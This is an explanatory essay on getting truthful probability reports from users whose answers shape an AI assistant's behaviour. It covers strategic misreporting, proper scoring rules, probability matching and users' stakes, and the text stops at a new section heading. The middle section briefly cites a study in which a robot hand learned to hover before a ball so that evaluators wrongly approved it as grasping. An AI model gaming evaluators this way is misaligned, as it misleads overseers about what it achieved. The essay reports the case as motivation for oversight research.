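# Getting truthful beliefs from users when their answers shape an AI assistant

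## Why an assistant would ask what users believe, and why they might misreport

Belief elicitation means asking people how likely they think something is. For example, an economist may ask a worker for the percent chance of losing their job in the coming year. AI assistants have a reason to ask such questions too. Suppose a user tells a travel assistant to drop a flight with a tight connection. The user may be unable to bear missing a flight, or may just think they will probably miss this connection. These explanations call for different bookings next time, but the refusal alone doesn't show which one is right.

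An assistant can ask users what they believe, but their answers may not be truthful, because users can often guess that what they say will change how the assistant behaves. A user who wants a more careful assistant, or a bolder one, then has a reason to distort the answer.

A belief is the probability a person assigns to an event. A report is the probability the person states, which may differ from the belief. A stake is anything the person gains or loses from the event or from a decision based on the report, excluding any payment for accuracy. A method of asking is incentive compatible when a truthful report is the respondent's best choice, given stated assumptions about the respondent. This property depends heavily on those assumptions, which an assistant's users may not meet.

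### The same choice from different beliefs

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. Manski (2004) objected in *Measuring Expectations* that a choice made under uncertainty depends on both wants and expectations, and that many combinations of the two produce the same choice.

Manski's example is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other a share of K dollars. If the other player accepts, they split the money that way; if not, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski combined two sets of values with three sets of expectations to get six types of proposer. Three types care only about their own money, and three care equally about both players' money. The expectations differ in how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. For four of the six types, including two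 of the three selfish ones, the best offer is exactly half. For instance, a selfish proposer who thinks an offer of c dollars has a c/K chance of acceptance expects to earn (K − c)c/K, which is highest at c = K/2. An even split is therefore very weak evidence that a proposer values fairness.

Economists typically assumed that people's expectations were correct instead of measuring them. Manski found this implausible, because a teenager estimating the returns to college faces the same inferential problems as labour economists, who disagree about the answer. The assumption can also mislead researchers. If young people ignore their own ability when they predict what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings. Manski recommended asking people for their subjective probabilities, which economists running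 surveys had increasingly done since the early 1990s.

### A declined gamble

The problem fits into one line of algebra. A user turns down a gamble that gains 1 with probability p and otherwise costs L. Here L measures how much the bad outcome hurts, in units of the good one, and the assistant wants to learn it. The gamble is worth p − (1 − p)L to the user on average. A user who goes by that average declines when it is negative, which means when

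L > p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds of winning, as the user saw them. Declining shows that L is above 4 if the user believed p = 0.8, but only that L is above 1 if the user believed p = 0.5. An assistant that sees only the refusal cannot tell a person who dreads losses from a person who thought they had a 50% chance of winning.

So the assistant asks for p. Suppose a user who declined the gamble believed p was 0.5 but reports 0.8. The assistant concludes that a loss hurts this user more than four times as much as a gain pleases them, and it becomes more cautious on their behalf. The bound on L rises steeply as the reported p nears 1. A report of 0.9 puts L above 9, and a report of 0.95 puts it above 19. A user who accepts the gamble can also mislead the assistant by misreporting p. Acceptance shows that L is at most p/(1 − p), so overstating p raises this upper limit and allows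 for a more cautious user. Understating p makes the user look bolder, whether they accept or decline.

### Why more watching does not solve it

An alternative to asking users what they believe is to observe them for longer. Since the late 1990s, AI researchers have worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's reward function (a numerical description of what they want) from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function paired with a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases and limits, and false beliefs are one source of its errors.

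Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is nearly trivial, because one can always posit a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. It holds even if the observer can perfectly predict what the person will do in every situation. More surprisingly, preferring simple explanations does not help. A person who competently pursues a goal acts exactly like a person who has the opposite goal and gets everything backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer must make assumptions about people that observation cannot supply. An honest answer to "what did you think would happen?" would let the observer determine part of the planner without inferring it from behaviour, but treating the answer as honest is itself one of those assumptions.

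Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to infer beliefs from behaviour anyway. They reasoned that someone who steers badly may be acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about how the vehicle responds. Their algorithm takes tasks with known goals, finds the beliefs about physics that best explain the person's moves, and then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals in new tasks. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The inferred beliefs explained their moves better than the game's real physics did, and the program could use those beliefs to help the players.

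Reddy and colleagues say that their method can in principle run without knowing the user's goals, but that finding the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult. An ordinary assistant seems unlikely to have records of its user's behaviour labelled with what the user wanted at the time.

More recent theory goes the other way and uses people's beliefs to infer their values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts with a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball because human evaluators, watching on video, thought it had grasped the ball and approved. If the trainers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have credited the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré show that when an evaluator's beliefs are known, their values can be inferred from their feedback, except for a specific ambiguity. That ambiguity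 disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about what they were shown cover enough combinations of the features they care about. This is a strong reason to want to know people's beliefs, but the theory takes those beliefs as given, so someone still has to supply them.

### Assistants that ask

People often ask assistants to do things based on mistaken beliefs. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real exchanges between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. In a typical case, a user sees an error about a missing module and asks the agent to reinstall the package, but the package is already installed and the program is running in the wrong environment. Agents spotted the flaw and adapted to it in only 19.1% of cases with flawed instructions. On the paper's benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions scored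 about 13 points higher on average when it was prompted to work out the user's beliefs first and then use them.

Beliefs also shape what people say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that students' educational preferences can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting these theories changes their preferences.

Other systems ask the user directly. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that simulates the possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its actions, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically in clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences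 for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes an assistant that asks questions such as whether the user prefers healthy or indulgent snacks, then saves the answers as a list of rules for later use. One answer can therefore affect many later decisions, so the user has more at stake when giving it.

These experiments mostly cannot show whether users would distort their answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model play the user, with instructions that spelled out the user's true intent. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, used a similar setup to test whether asking questions helps a model find goals that a user left out, and found that it does in some domains. The simulated users had no reason to mislead anyone. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) is slightly more realistic. Its model treats each question as a burden on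 the user, and the paper mentions that a person planning a holiday may not want to reveal their exact financial status, although withholding that information is different from lying about it.

### When honesty is the best answer

An assistant has good reason to take the user's word if both benefit from the same outcomes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's actual reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to build those motives in. Later versions keep the shared payoff but handle much larger problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025), for example, handles a Minecraft-like building game with around 10^400 possible goals.

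If the user and the assistant share a payoff, and the assistant takes answers at face value, the user can't gain by lying. Let t stand for everything relevant that the user knows, both what they believe and what they want, and let a(t) be the best action for that user. The assistant does a(t) if the user says t, and a(t′) if the user says t′. Since a(t) is already the best action for this user, a(t′) can at most match it.

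A user who exaggerates L can miss a gamble worth taking. Suppose L is 2 and the user and assistant agree that a new opportunity has a 0.75 chance of success. The opportunity is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 to the user, so an assistant that knows L will take it. If the user has exaggerated and the assistant uses L = 4, it calculates a value of 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 and turns the opportunity down.

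Honesty is only weakly best, because a false answer sometimes makes no difference. If the new opportunity had had a 0.9 chance of success, the assistant would have taken it whether L was 2 or 4, and the false answer would have done no harm. Users who share the assistant's interests have no motive to lie, but they may also have very little motive to think hard about their answers.

The second qualification is that the user must be able to say everything relevant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human who acts as if the robot were not there is, in general, a poor teacher. In their example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that started with no information about the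 human's preferences then infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, and the robot understands the signal, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

A user who can report only one number may do the same thing with a belief. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of user, with L at 0.5, 2 and 6, and one of the middle kind has declined a gamble that they believed had p = 0.5. An honest report rules out the first kind, so the assistant uses the average of the other two, which is 4, and passes up the opportunity with the 0.75 chance. If the user claims to have believed 0.3, the refusal rules out none of the three kinds, the average drops to about 2.8, and the assistant takes the bet, as this user wanted. The lie helps the user even though the user and the assistant want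 the same thing, because the user could report only a belief and not that a loss hurts them about twice as much as a gain pleases them. If they could report both, telling the truth would work just as well for them.

Even when users and the assistant have the same interests, honest answers are possible but not guaranteed. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) discusses "cheap talk", meaning messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. He notes that when sender and receiver have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but that there is also always one in which the messages carry no information. If the assistant ignores the answers, users may as well answer at random, and if they answer at random, the assistant is right to ignore them.

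### How interests come apart

The argument for honesty assumed one user and an assistant that does precisely what that user would choose. The argument can fail in at least four ways. Single numbers are easier to follow than bounds, so suppose now that the assistant asks about a gamble the user was exactly undecided about. Then L equals the odds, p/(1 − p).

The provider may also want a margin of safety. Suppose it makes the assistant double whatever L it infers. A user with L = 2 was undecided at p = 2/3, and if they report that honestly, the assistant acts on L = 4. If they say 1/2 instead, the assistant infers L = 1, doubles it, and acts on 2, as the user wanted. This user understates p, while someone who wants a more cautious assistant overstates it, so a designer cannot correct for misreporting without knowing the direction of the conflict. Small conflicts may do no harm when the possible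 answers are far apart. In Wolitzky's example, the truth can be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the sender would like the receiver to act as if it were 3/16 higher. When the truth is 0, claiming 1/4 leaves the sender 1/16 from their ideal, while honesty leaves them 3/16 away, so they exaggerate. If the conflict were less than 1/8, claiming 1/4 would leave them further from their ideal than honesty would, so they would tell the truth.

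Users may also share a model, which gives each of them a reason to exaggerate to shift the shared settings in their favor. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) raised this danger for robots that serve several people.

A single user's interests can conflict over time. Suppose a share trader has L = 3 on a calm evening but knows that in a rising market they will act as if L were 1. If the assistant averages what it learns on the two occasions, it will settle on 2. The calm user can bring the average back to 3 by posing as someone with L = 5, reporting 5/6 instead of the true 3/4. Whether this counts as deceiving the assistant or using it sensibly depends on which of the two selves it ought to serve. Users would have much less reason to pretend if the assistant let them openly ask for a lock on later decisions.

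Finally, the user may think that the assistant discounts their reports. Someone who believes 0.7 and expects the assistant to move every report halfway towards 0.5 has to say 0.9 to get 0.7 across. If the assistant in fact takes reports at face value, it infers L = 9, when an honest report would have given about 2.3. A user who expects the assistant to overrule their view of the next gamble may likewise shade an answer about the last one to get the decision they want.

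Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a problem similar to that of interpreting people who may be compensating in this way. They compared a literal robot, which takes behaviour at face value, with a "pedagogic" one, which assumes that the human is choosing actions in order to teach. They proved that in any game with shared payoffs, a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so a pedagogic robot cannot do better with that human. If the human then starts teaching the literal robot, the result can only stay the same or improve. They also tested the two robots on demonstrations from sixty people who had walked through a grid of safe and penalised coloured tiles. The literal robot guessed the rewards slightly better even when people were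 trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

This is a fair argument against second-guessing users whose interests match the assistant's. It doesn't apply to a user who understates p to get around a safety margin, because that user and the assistant no longer share the same payoffs.

### Telling false answers apart

A false report is a statement that differs from what the user believes. The programmer who mistakenly thinks the package is missing, and says so, has reported truthfully, and the assistant has learned what it needed to know. False reports have four main sources.

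Strategic misreporting means stating a false belief to change what the assistant does with the answer, as in all the calculated lies above. Hedging means stating a false belief to reduce risk, and it is possible only when users are rewarded for accuracy. Suppose a user thinks a project has an 80% chance of finishing on time, will earn a bonus if it does, and also earns credit for accurate forecasts. By reporting 60%, the user loses less credit if the project is late and the bonus disappears. The user may do this without caring what the assistant does with the answer.

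Confused users misunderstand the question or the payment. For example, they might give the chance of losing when the assistant asked for the chance of winning. Careless users understand well enough but don't bother to answer accurately. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) treats low effort as a danger alongside strategic reporting when nobody can check the answers against the truth. A careless answer can do as much damage as a lie. For example, a user who believes the chance is 80% but types 50% to get rid of the question has told the assistant that L may be as low as 1.

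A single answer rarely shows which of the four causes produced it, but researchers can separate them by changing the conditions and seeing how the answers change. If people know that nothing will be done with their reports, strategic misreporting should stop and the other three should continue. Removing the payment for accuracy should stop hedging. Better explanations should reduce confusion, and shorter questionnaires or a reward for effort should reduce carelessness.

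Some answers don't fit neatly into any of the four categories. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people's accounts of when they want help with emails did not match the emails they actually wanted help with. The paper suggests that people overrate urgency partly because urgent emails are easier to remember, and partly because wanting to save mental effort sounds less professional. The first reason is an honest memory error. The second looks more like strategy, but the user is protecting their image and may not be trying to change the assistant's behaviour.

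The remedies can also interfere with each other. Paying for accuracy gives a careless user a reason to think, but it also makes hedging possible and adds rules the user might misunderstand.

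## Theory: payments that make honesty the best answer

A badly designed payment for accuracy can reward people for lying. Suppose a person reports a probability q for an event, and the asker pays q dollars if the event happens and 1 − q dollars if it doesn't. If the person believes the event has an 80% chance, they expect to earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 dollars by honestly reporting 0.8, but 0.80 dollars by reporting 1. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than not expects to earn the most by claiming to be certain of it.

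Proper scoring rules and probability matching both fix this flaw, in different ways. The standard versions of both assume that respondents care only about the payment.

### The quadratic scoring rule

The quadratic scoring rule goes back to a formula that Brier published in 1950. It is by far the most used rule for eliciting probabilities, according to Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods. In its simplest form, the respondent starts with a dollar and loses the squared distance between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The respondent therefore receives

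1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it does not.

A respondent with belief p expects to receive

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Multiplying out the squares and regrouping gives the right-hand side. The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can change it. The last term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the truthful report is better than any other.

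Schlag and colleagues also describe a market that creates the same incentives. The respondent buys claims that each pay a dollar if the event happens. The price starts at zero and rises steadily, and the respondent chooses when to stop buying. Someone with a belief of 0.8 values a claim at 80 cents, so they should stop when the price gets there. They would overpay by continuing past that point and miss some bargains by stopping earlier. But stopping slightly early costs almost nothing, since a claim priced at 79 cents is worth only one cent more to them.

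The quadratic rule is one of infinitely many proper rules. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, explains why with a menu of bets. Suppose the menu offers $100 if an event happens, $100 if it doesn't, or $75 either way. Someone who maximises average earnings takes the first bet if they think the event's probability is above 0.75, the second if they think it is below 0.25, and the sure $75 in between. Adding more bets narrows these ranges until every belief has its own best bet, so reporting a belief amounts to choosing from the menu. The logarithmic rule is another such menu, in which the payment depends on the logarithm of the probability the respondent gave to what happened. Its penalty is infinite for someone who declares an event impossible and then sees it happen.

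### Why risk aversion pulls reports toward one half

The derivation assumed that respondents care only about average earnings. Most people would also like to avoid a bad result. With a belief of 0.8, an honest report earns 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't. A report of 0.7 earns 91 or 51 cents. It lowers average earnings by one cent but narrows the gap between the two results from 60 cents to 40, so a cautious person may prefer it.

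How far they go depends on how cautious they are. A person whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment does best by reporting about 0.74. If this person was exactly undecided about a gamble and an assistant takes the report at face value, the assistant will infer that a loss hurts them about 2.8 times as much as a gain pleases them, when the true figure is 4. They aren't trying to influence the assistant. They also aren't hedging in the strict sense, because the risk comes from the accuracy payment itself, not from a loss elsewhere.

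Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, proved that under a broad class of proper scoring rules with two possible outcomes, a risk-averse respondent's report lies between one half and their belief. More risk-averse people report closer to one half, and someone whose belief is exactly one half reports it truthfully. With three or more outcomes, the reported probabilities are closer together than the beliefs, but they don't all move toward equal probabilities. In one example, a respondent believes three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65, and reports the first as about 0.35, which is above one third even though the belief was below it.

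One remedy is to make the payments small, since people are thought to be nearly indifferent to risk over small sums. Whether this works depends on the person. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give a formula for one kind of risk-averse respondent under the logarithmic rule. With a suitable degree of risk aversion, this respondent reports 0.67 when their belief is 0.8, but reports 0.78 if the payments are cut to a tenth. The person with square-root satisfaction, however, reports 0.74 whatever the size of the payments. Smaller payments also give people less reason to think about their answers.

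If the asker knows how the respondent values money, it can adjust the payments to compensate, an idea that *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* traces to Winkler in 1969. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) leaves the payments unchanged and corrects the reports afterwards. Respondents first report probabilities under the quadratic rule for events whose probabilities they already know. The asker then uses the relationship between each person's reports and the known probabilities to infer that person's beliefs from their later reports.

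An earlier version of the method, in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001), shows how the correction works. Participants chose among 21 gambles with the same payments as the quadratic rule gives for reports of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. In one round, each gamble had an 80% chance of making its first payment, decided by a die roll. A risk-neutral person would choose the gamble for a report of 80%. If someone chose the one for 70%, the researchers would treat a later report of 70% from that person as a belief of 80%.

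This correction works even if nobody knows why the person shades their reports. The same procedure handles risk aversion and a tendency to misjudge stated probabilities. But it can't recover a belief if the person gives the same report for several beliefs. One participant's choices were the same for every probability from 90% to 100%, so the researchers would have had to treat a report of 100% as 95%, the middle of the range. They also excluded three of the 21 participants because their choices sometimes moved in the wrong direction as the probability rose. An assistant using this method would have to put every user through a round of gambles before it could interpret their answers.

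### The binarized scoring rule

Another solution is to pay with chances of winning a prize instead of with money. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, worked out a general version, which they published in 2013 as *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. For the probability of a single event, the procedure goes like this:

1. The respondent reports q.
2. Everyone sees whether the event happens, and the asker calculates the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if it happened and q² if it didn't.
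3. The asker draws a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
4. The respondent wins a fixed prize if the squared error is smaller than the random number, and otherwise gets nothing or a smaller prize.

The random draw turns the score into a probability. If a respondent reports 0.8 and the event happens, the squared error is 0.04, and the random number exceeds that 96% of the time. The only results are winning and not winning, so a cautious person and a gambler both want the highest overall chance of winning. That chance is the expected quadratic score from before, so reporting honestly is again the best strategy.

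For a respondent who believes the event has an 80% chance, the possible reports compare as follows.

| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Small lies cost the respondent very little. If the prize is $8 and the respondent's true belief is 0.8, a report of 0.7 costs 8 cents on average, and a report of 0.79 costs less than a tenth of a cent. The effect on an assistant can be much larger. If the user was undecided about a gamble, a report of 0.7 lowers the inferred pain of a loss from 4 to about 2.3. Even with a prize of $100, this user would give up only a dollar on average. Larger errors cost more, because the cost grows with the square of the distance between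 the report and the true belief. A careless user who types 50% to get rid of the question lowers their chance of winning the $8 prize by nine percentage points, which costs 72 cents on average.

Changing the payment formula can't strongly discourage small lies for everyone. Healy shows this using the gap between the chance of winning if the event happens and the chance if it doesn't. Under honest reporting, this gap is at least −1 for someone sure the event won't happen and at most +1 for someone sure it will, so it can rise by at most 2. The faster the gap rises around a given belief, the more a slight misreport of that belief lowers the person's overall chance of winning. A rule that penalizes misreports more around one belief must therefore penalize them less around another. The quadratic rule penalizes slight misreports equally at every belief, so no other rule has a stronger minimum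 incentive. To strengthen the incentive at every belief, the asker has to offer a bigger prize.

A badly chosen scale can weaken the incentive further. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, show that the asker can take any proper score with an upper and a lower limit, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and use it as the chance of winning. In their example, the chance of winning is 1 minus half the squared error. Honesty is still the best answer under this rule, but a respondent who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 lowers their chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

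If a respondent believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening, slightly lowering their report raises their chance of winning if the event doesn't happen by four times as much as it reduces their chance of winning if it does. Healy points out that this ratio equals the odds, p/(1 − p), under every incentive-compatible scoring rule. Honesty is best only because the event is also four times as likely to happen as not. Respondents who compare the two chances of winning without weighting them by their own belief will find the lower report attractive.

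The binarized rule therefore doesn't require people to be neutral about risk, but they do have to combine probabilities correctly. They must treat an 80% chance of getting a 96% chance of the prize, plus a 20% chance of getting a 36% chance, as an 84% chance. People may not combine chances this way, especially when the 80% is a personal judgement and the other figures come from a random number generator. Healy gives the example of a respondent who values a bet on an event as much as a 60% chance of the prize, but combines chances differently. Under one version of the binarized rule, this person does best by reporting 85% instead of 60%.

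### Probability matching

Probability matching asks respondents to compare chances instead of combining them. It finds the known chance of winning a prize that the respondent values as much as a bet on the event. Economists also call it the BDM method for probabilities, after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who in 1964 proposed a similar way to learn what people would pay for something. Grether suggested it for beliefs in 1981, several people rediscovered it, and Karni formalized it in 2009.

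In the simplest form, the respondent reports how likely they think an event is, say 80%. The asker then draws a random percentage, x%. If x is below 80, the respondent gets a bet that pays a prize if the event happens. If x is 80 or more, they get a lottery that pays the same prize with probability x%.

Suppose the respondent's belief is 80% but they report 70%. If x comes out at 75, they get a lottery with a 75% chance of paying instead of a bet that they think has an 80% chance. If they report 90% and x comes out at 85, they get the bet and miss a lottery with an 85% chance. If x falls outside the range between the report and the belief, the lie changes nothing, so by their own estimate, lying can lower their chance of winning but never raise it.

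Hao and Houser (2011), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, call this the "declarative" form and compare it with a "clock" form that Karni also proposed. In the clock form, a percentage on a screen rises from zero. The respondent starts with the bet on the event and drops out when they would rather have a lottery with the chance of winning shown. A dummy bidder drops out at a randomly chosen percentage, x. The respondent keeps the bet if the dummy drops out first, and gets a lottery with an x% chance of winning if they drop out first themselves. Someone who thinks the event has an 80% chance should stay in until the screen shows 80, because until then the bet is better than the lottery shown.

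Respondents face an easier question with the clock, but the asker learns less. If the dummy drops out at 55, the asker learns only that the respondent was still in at 55. This can be useful when some respondents don't understand the rules, because some of their mistaken exits are never recorded. Hao and Houser show that the clock is more accurate than a stated number if there are enough of these respondents.

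The third form is a list of choices. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends explaining the method this way. Each of 100 rows offers a choice between the same bet on the event, say $20 if it happens, and a lottery for $20. The lottery has a 1% chance of paying in the first row, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. The respondent chooses one option in each row, and the asker picks a row at random and pays out the option chosen there. Someone with a belief of 0.8 takes the bet in the first 79 rows, has no preference in row 80, and takes the lottery after that. To save time, they can name the row where they would switch.

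Respondents can easily see why they should be honest here, because a lie means choosing the less attractive option in some row, and that row might be the one that counts. They don't have to add or multiply any chances. They only have to avoid a set of choices that is worse in some rows and better in none. Healy proves that this requirement is weaker than the one for the binarized rule. Anyone who would be truthful under every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule would also be truthful on the list, but the reverse need not hold. The respondent who was tempted to report 85% would still switch at 60% on the list.

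The drawback is that lying lowers the chance of winning even less than it does under the binarized rule in the table. With a belief of 0.8 and every x equally likely, an honest respondent has an 82% chance of winning, and one who reports 0.7 has an 81.5% chance. The lie matters only when x falls between 0.7 and 0.8, which happens one time in ten, and it then lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points on average. The overall loss is therefore half a point, compared with one point under the binarized rule. An asker with a rough idea of the answer can make the rows near it more likely to count, which increases the loss from lying in that region. Healy warns that this would probably be harder to explain.

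The current guide to these methods is Healy and Leo's chapter *Belief Elicitation: A User's Guide* (December 2025). On *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a web page of ready-made examples that refers readers to the chapter for details, Healy recommends the list for the probability of an event. Respondents don't need to fill in the list or even see it when they answer. The instructions or a pop-up explain it, and the respondent types in a single number. Healy also advises asking about one case instead of a proportion. "What is the chance that a randomly chosen person cooperated?" has one number as its answer, while a belief about the share of people who cooperated is a whole distribution. An assistant should likewise ask about the chance of missing this connection instead of the share of connections the user expects to miss.

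### What the payments take for granted

All of these methods depend on the asker and the respondent finding out what happened. Healy knows of no strictly incentive-compatible way to elicit beliefs about events that nobody can observe and verify, and suspects there isn't one. Schlag and colleagues also assume that the report doesn't affect the outcome. An assistant can easily violate both conditions. If a traveller reports a 60% chance of missing a connection and the assistant books a later flight, nobody will learn whether the traveller would have made the connection.

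Respondents must also trust the asker to pay, though distrust distorts answers more under some methods than others. Suppose a user suspects that the company's random number generator is rigged, so that a lottery with a stated chance of x really pays only 0.9x. The user still trusts the bet on the event, because anyone can check whether the event happened. Under probability matching, a user who believes the event has a 0.8 chance should report 0.89, because a lottery would need that stated chance to be as good as the bet. The same suspicion does no harm under the binarized rule, because it lowers the chance of winning by the same proportion for every report. Probability matching is also safe if the user distrusts both options equally. Healy's advice to run the lotteries with a physical device, such as dice, should help in a laboratory but is less use to an assistant on a phone.

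Respondents must want the prize and prefer a better chance of winning it, which is the least controversial assumption. Their beliefs must also behave like probabilities. Some people dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Such a person might think an event is as likely as not, but consider a bet either on it or against it only as good as a known 45% chance of the prize. Probability matching would then give 45% for the event and 45% for its opposite. These answers would measure the person's willingness to bet, which here is lower than their belief.

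Finally, the respondent must have no stake. Hossain and Okui say this limit applies to their own rule and every other scoring rule, unless the asker knows exactly how the respondent values money. They didn't expect it to matter much in a laboratory, where participants seldom care about a randomly generated number, but users of an assistant have a stake whenever their answers change what it does for them.

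## Theory: respondents who care what is done with their answer

A traveller about to change planes has a stake in the event because they care whether they make the connection, even if nobody uses their forecast. If an assistant will rebook them based on that forecast, they also have a stake in the decision because they care what it books. Either stake can make payments for accuracy fail, for different reasons.

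### A stake in the event

Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 20% chance of missing the connection, and the assistant asks about it using probability matching with a $20 prize. If they miss the connection, they will be stuck at the airport overnight, and $20 will be worth twice as much to them as it would be at home. A bet on missing the connection pays out only in that case, while a lottery with a 20% chance of winning pays out mostly when they make the connection and the money is less useful. The traveller therefore prefers the bet until the lottery's chance of winning reaches one third.

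To see where one third comes from, let v₁ be the satisfaction the prize adds if the event happens, and v₀ the satisfaction it adds if the event doesn't happen. With belief p, the bet is worth pv₁, and a lottery with chance x is worth x(pv₁ + (1 − p)v₀). The two are equal when

x/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p) × v₁/v₀.

The reported odds are the true odds multiplied by how much more the prize matters if the event happens. Here the reported odds are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, which is a probability of one third. The binarized scoring rule leads to the same formula. Both methods work only if the prize is worth the same to the respondent whether or not the event happens. The traveller is hedging, but it may not feel like lying because they do prefer the bet.

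*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens. If every extra dollar is worth the same to the respondent, all three methods produce truthful reports. If extra dollars matter less as the respondent gets richer, but the respondent has no other stake in the event, lotteries still produce truthful reports, and the other two methods do so in the limit as the payments shrink to zero. If the respondent also has a stake, all three can give wrong answers.

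Small payments don't solve this problem. A stranded traveller values even $2 more than they would at home, so v₁/v₀ stays well above 1 however small the prize is.

Kadane and colleagues report particularly extreme results for a market in equilibrium, and the formula helps explain them. Suppose a cautious trader believes an event has an 80% chance and can pay 60 cents for a claim worth a dollar if it happens. Each claim they buy makes them richer if the event happens and poorer if it doesn't, so an extra dollar matters less and less to them in the first case. They stop buying when one more claim is worth exactly 60 cents to them. Answering a question for a small prize is one more trade of the same kind, so they report 60%. Another trader who believes the chance is 70% buys fewer claims but also reports 60%, so the asker learns only the market price, which was already public.

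The assistant can't tell from a report of one third what the traveller believes. They might believe one third and have no stake, believe 20% and value the prize twice as much if they miss the connection, or believe 50% and value it half as much. *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (Karni and Safra, 1995) addresses the general form of this problem. Every bet on the event reflects the belief multiplied by the stake, so more bets of the same kind don't separate them.

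Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, found two partial solutions for respondents whose wealth depends on the event in ways the asker can't see. The first assumes that there is a limit to how good or bad money can make someone's life. A bet between an immense fortune and complete ruin then covers nearly the whole range whatever else happens, so v₁ and v₀ are almost equal and the bias disappears. But nobody can offer such bets. The second is to infer the respondent's wealth from their earlier choices before asking for any probabilities. This is more practical, but an assistant that could already infer so much from a user's choices would have less need to ask.

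Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposed adding a second event, the proxy. The respondent must have no stake in the proxy once the first event is settled. For example, suppose the airline's app secretly flags some connections as risky and reveals the flags afterwards. The assistant asks how likely a flag is if the traveller misses the connection, and settles that bet only if they do miss it. They are stranded in any case, so the prize is worth the same to them with or without a flag. The assistant then asks how likely a flag is if they make the connection. Suppose the traveller answers 70% and 20%, and everyone knows that the app flags 30% of connections like this one. Then

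0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.3,

which gives p = 0.2, their true belief.

This method is clever, but it needs a suitable proxy, and in this example the traveller must also accept the 30% figure. A traveller who privately put the chance of a flag at 35% would give the same answers if their belief were 30%, but the assistant would still calculate 20%. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables, a statistical technique that uses one variable to get around a problem with another. Good instruments are often hard to find, and good proxies probably are too.

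### A stake in the decision

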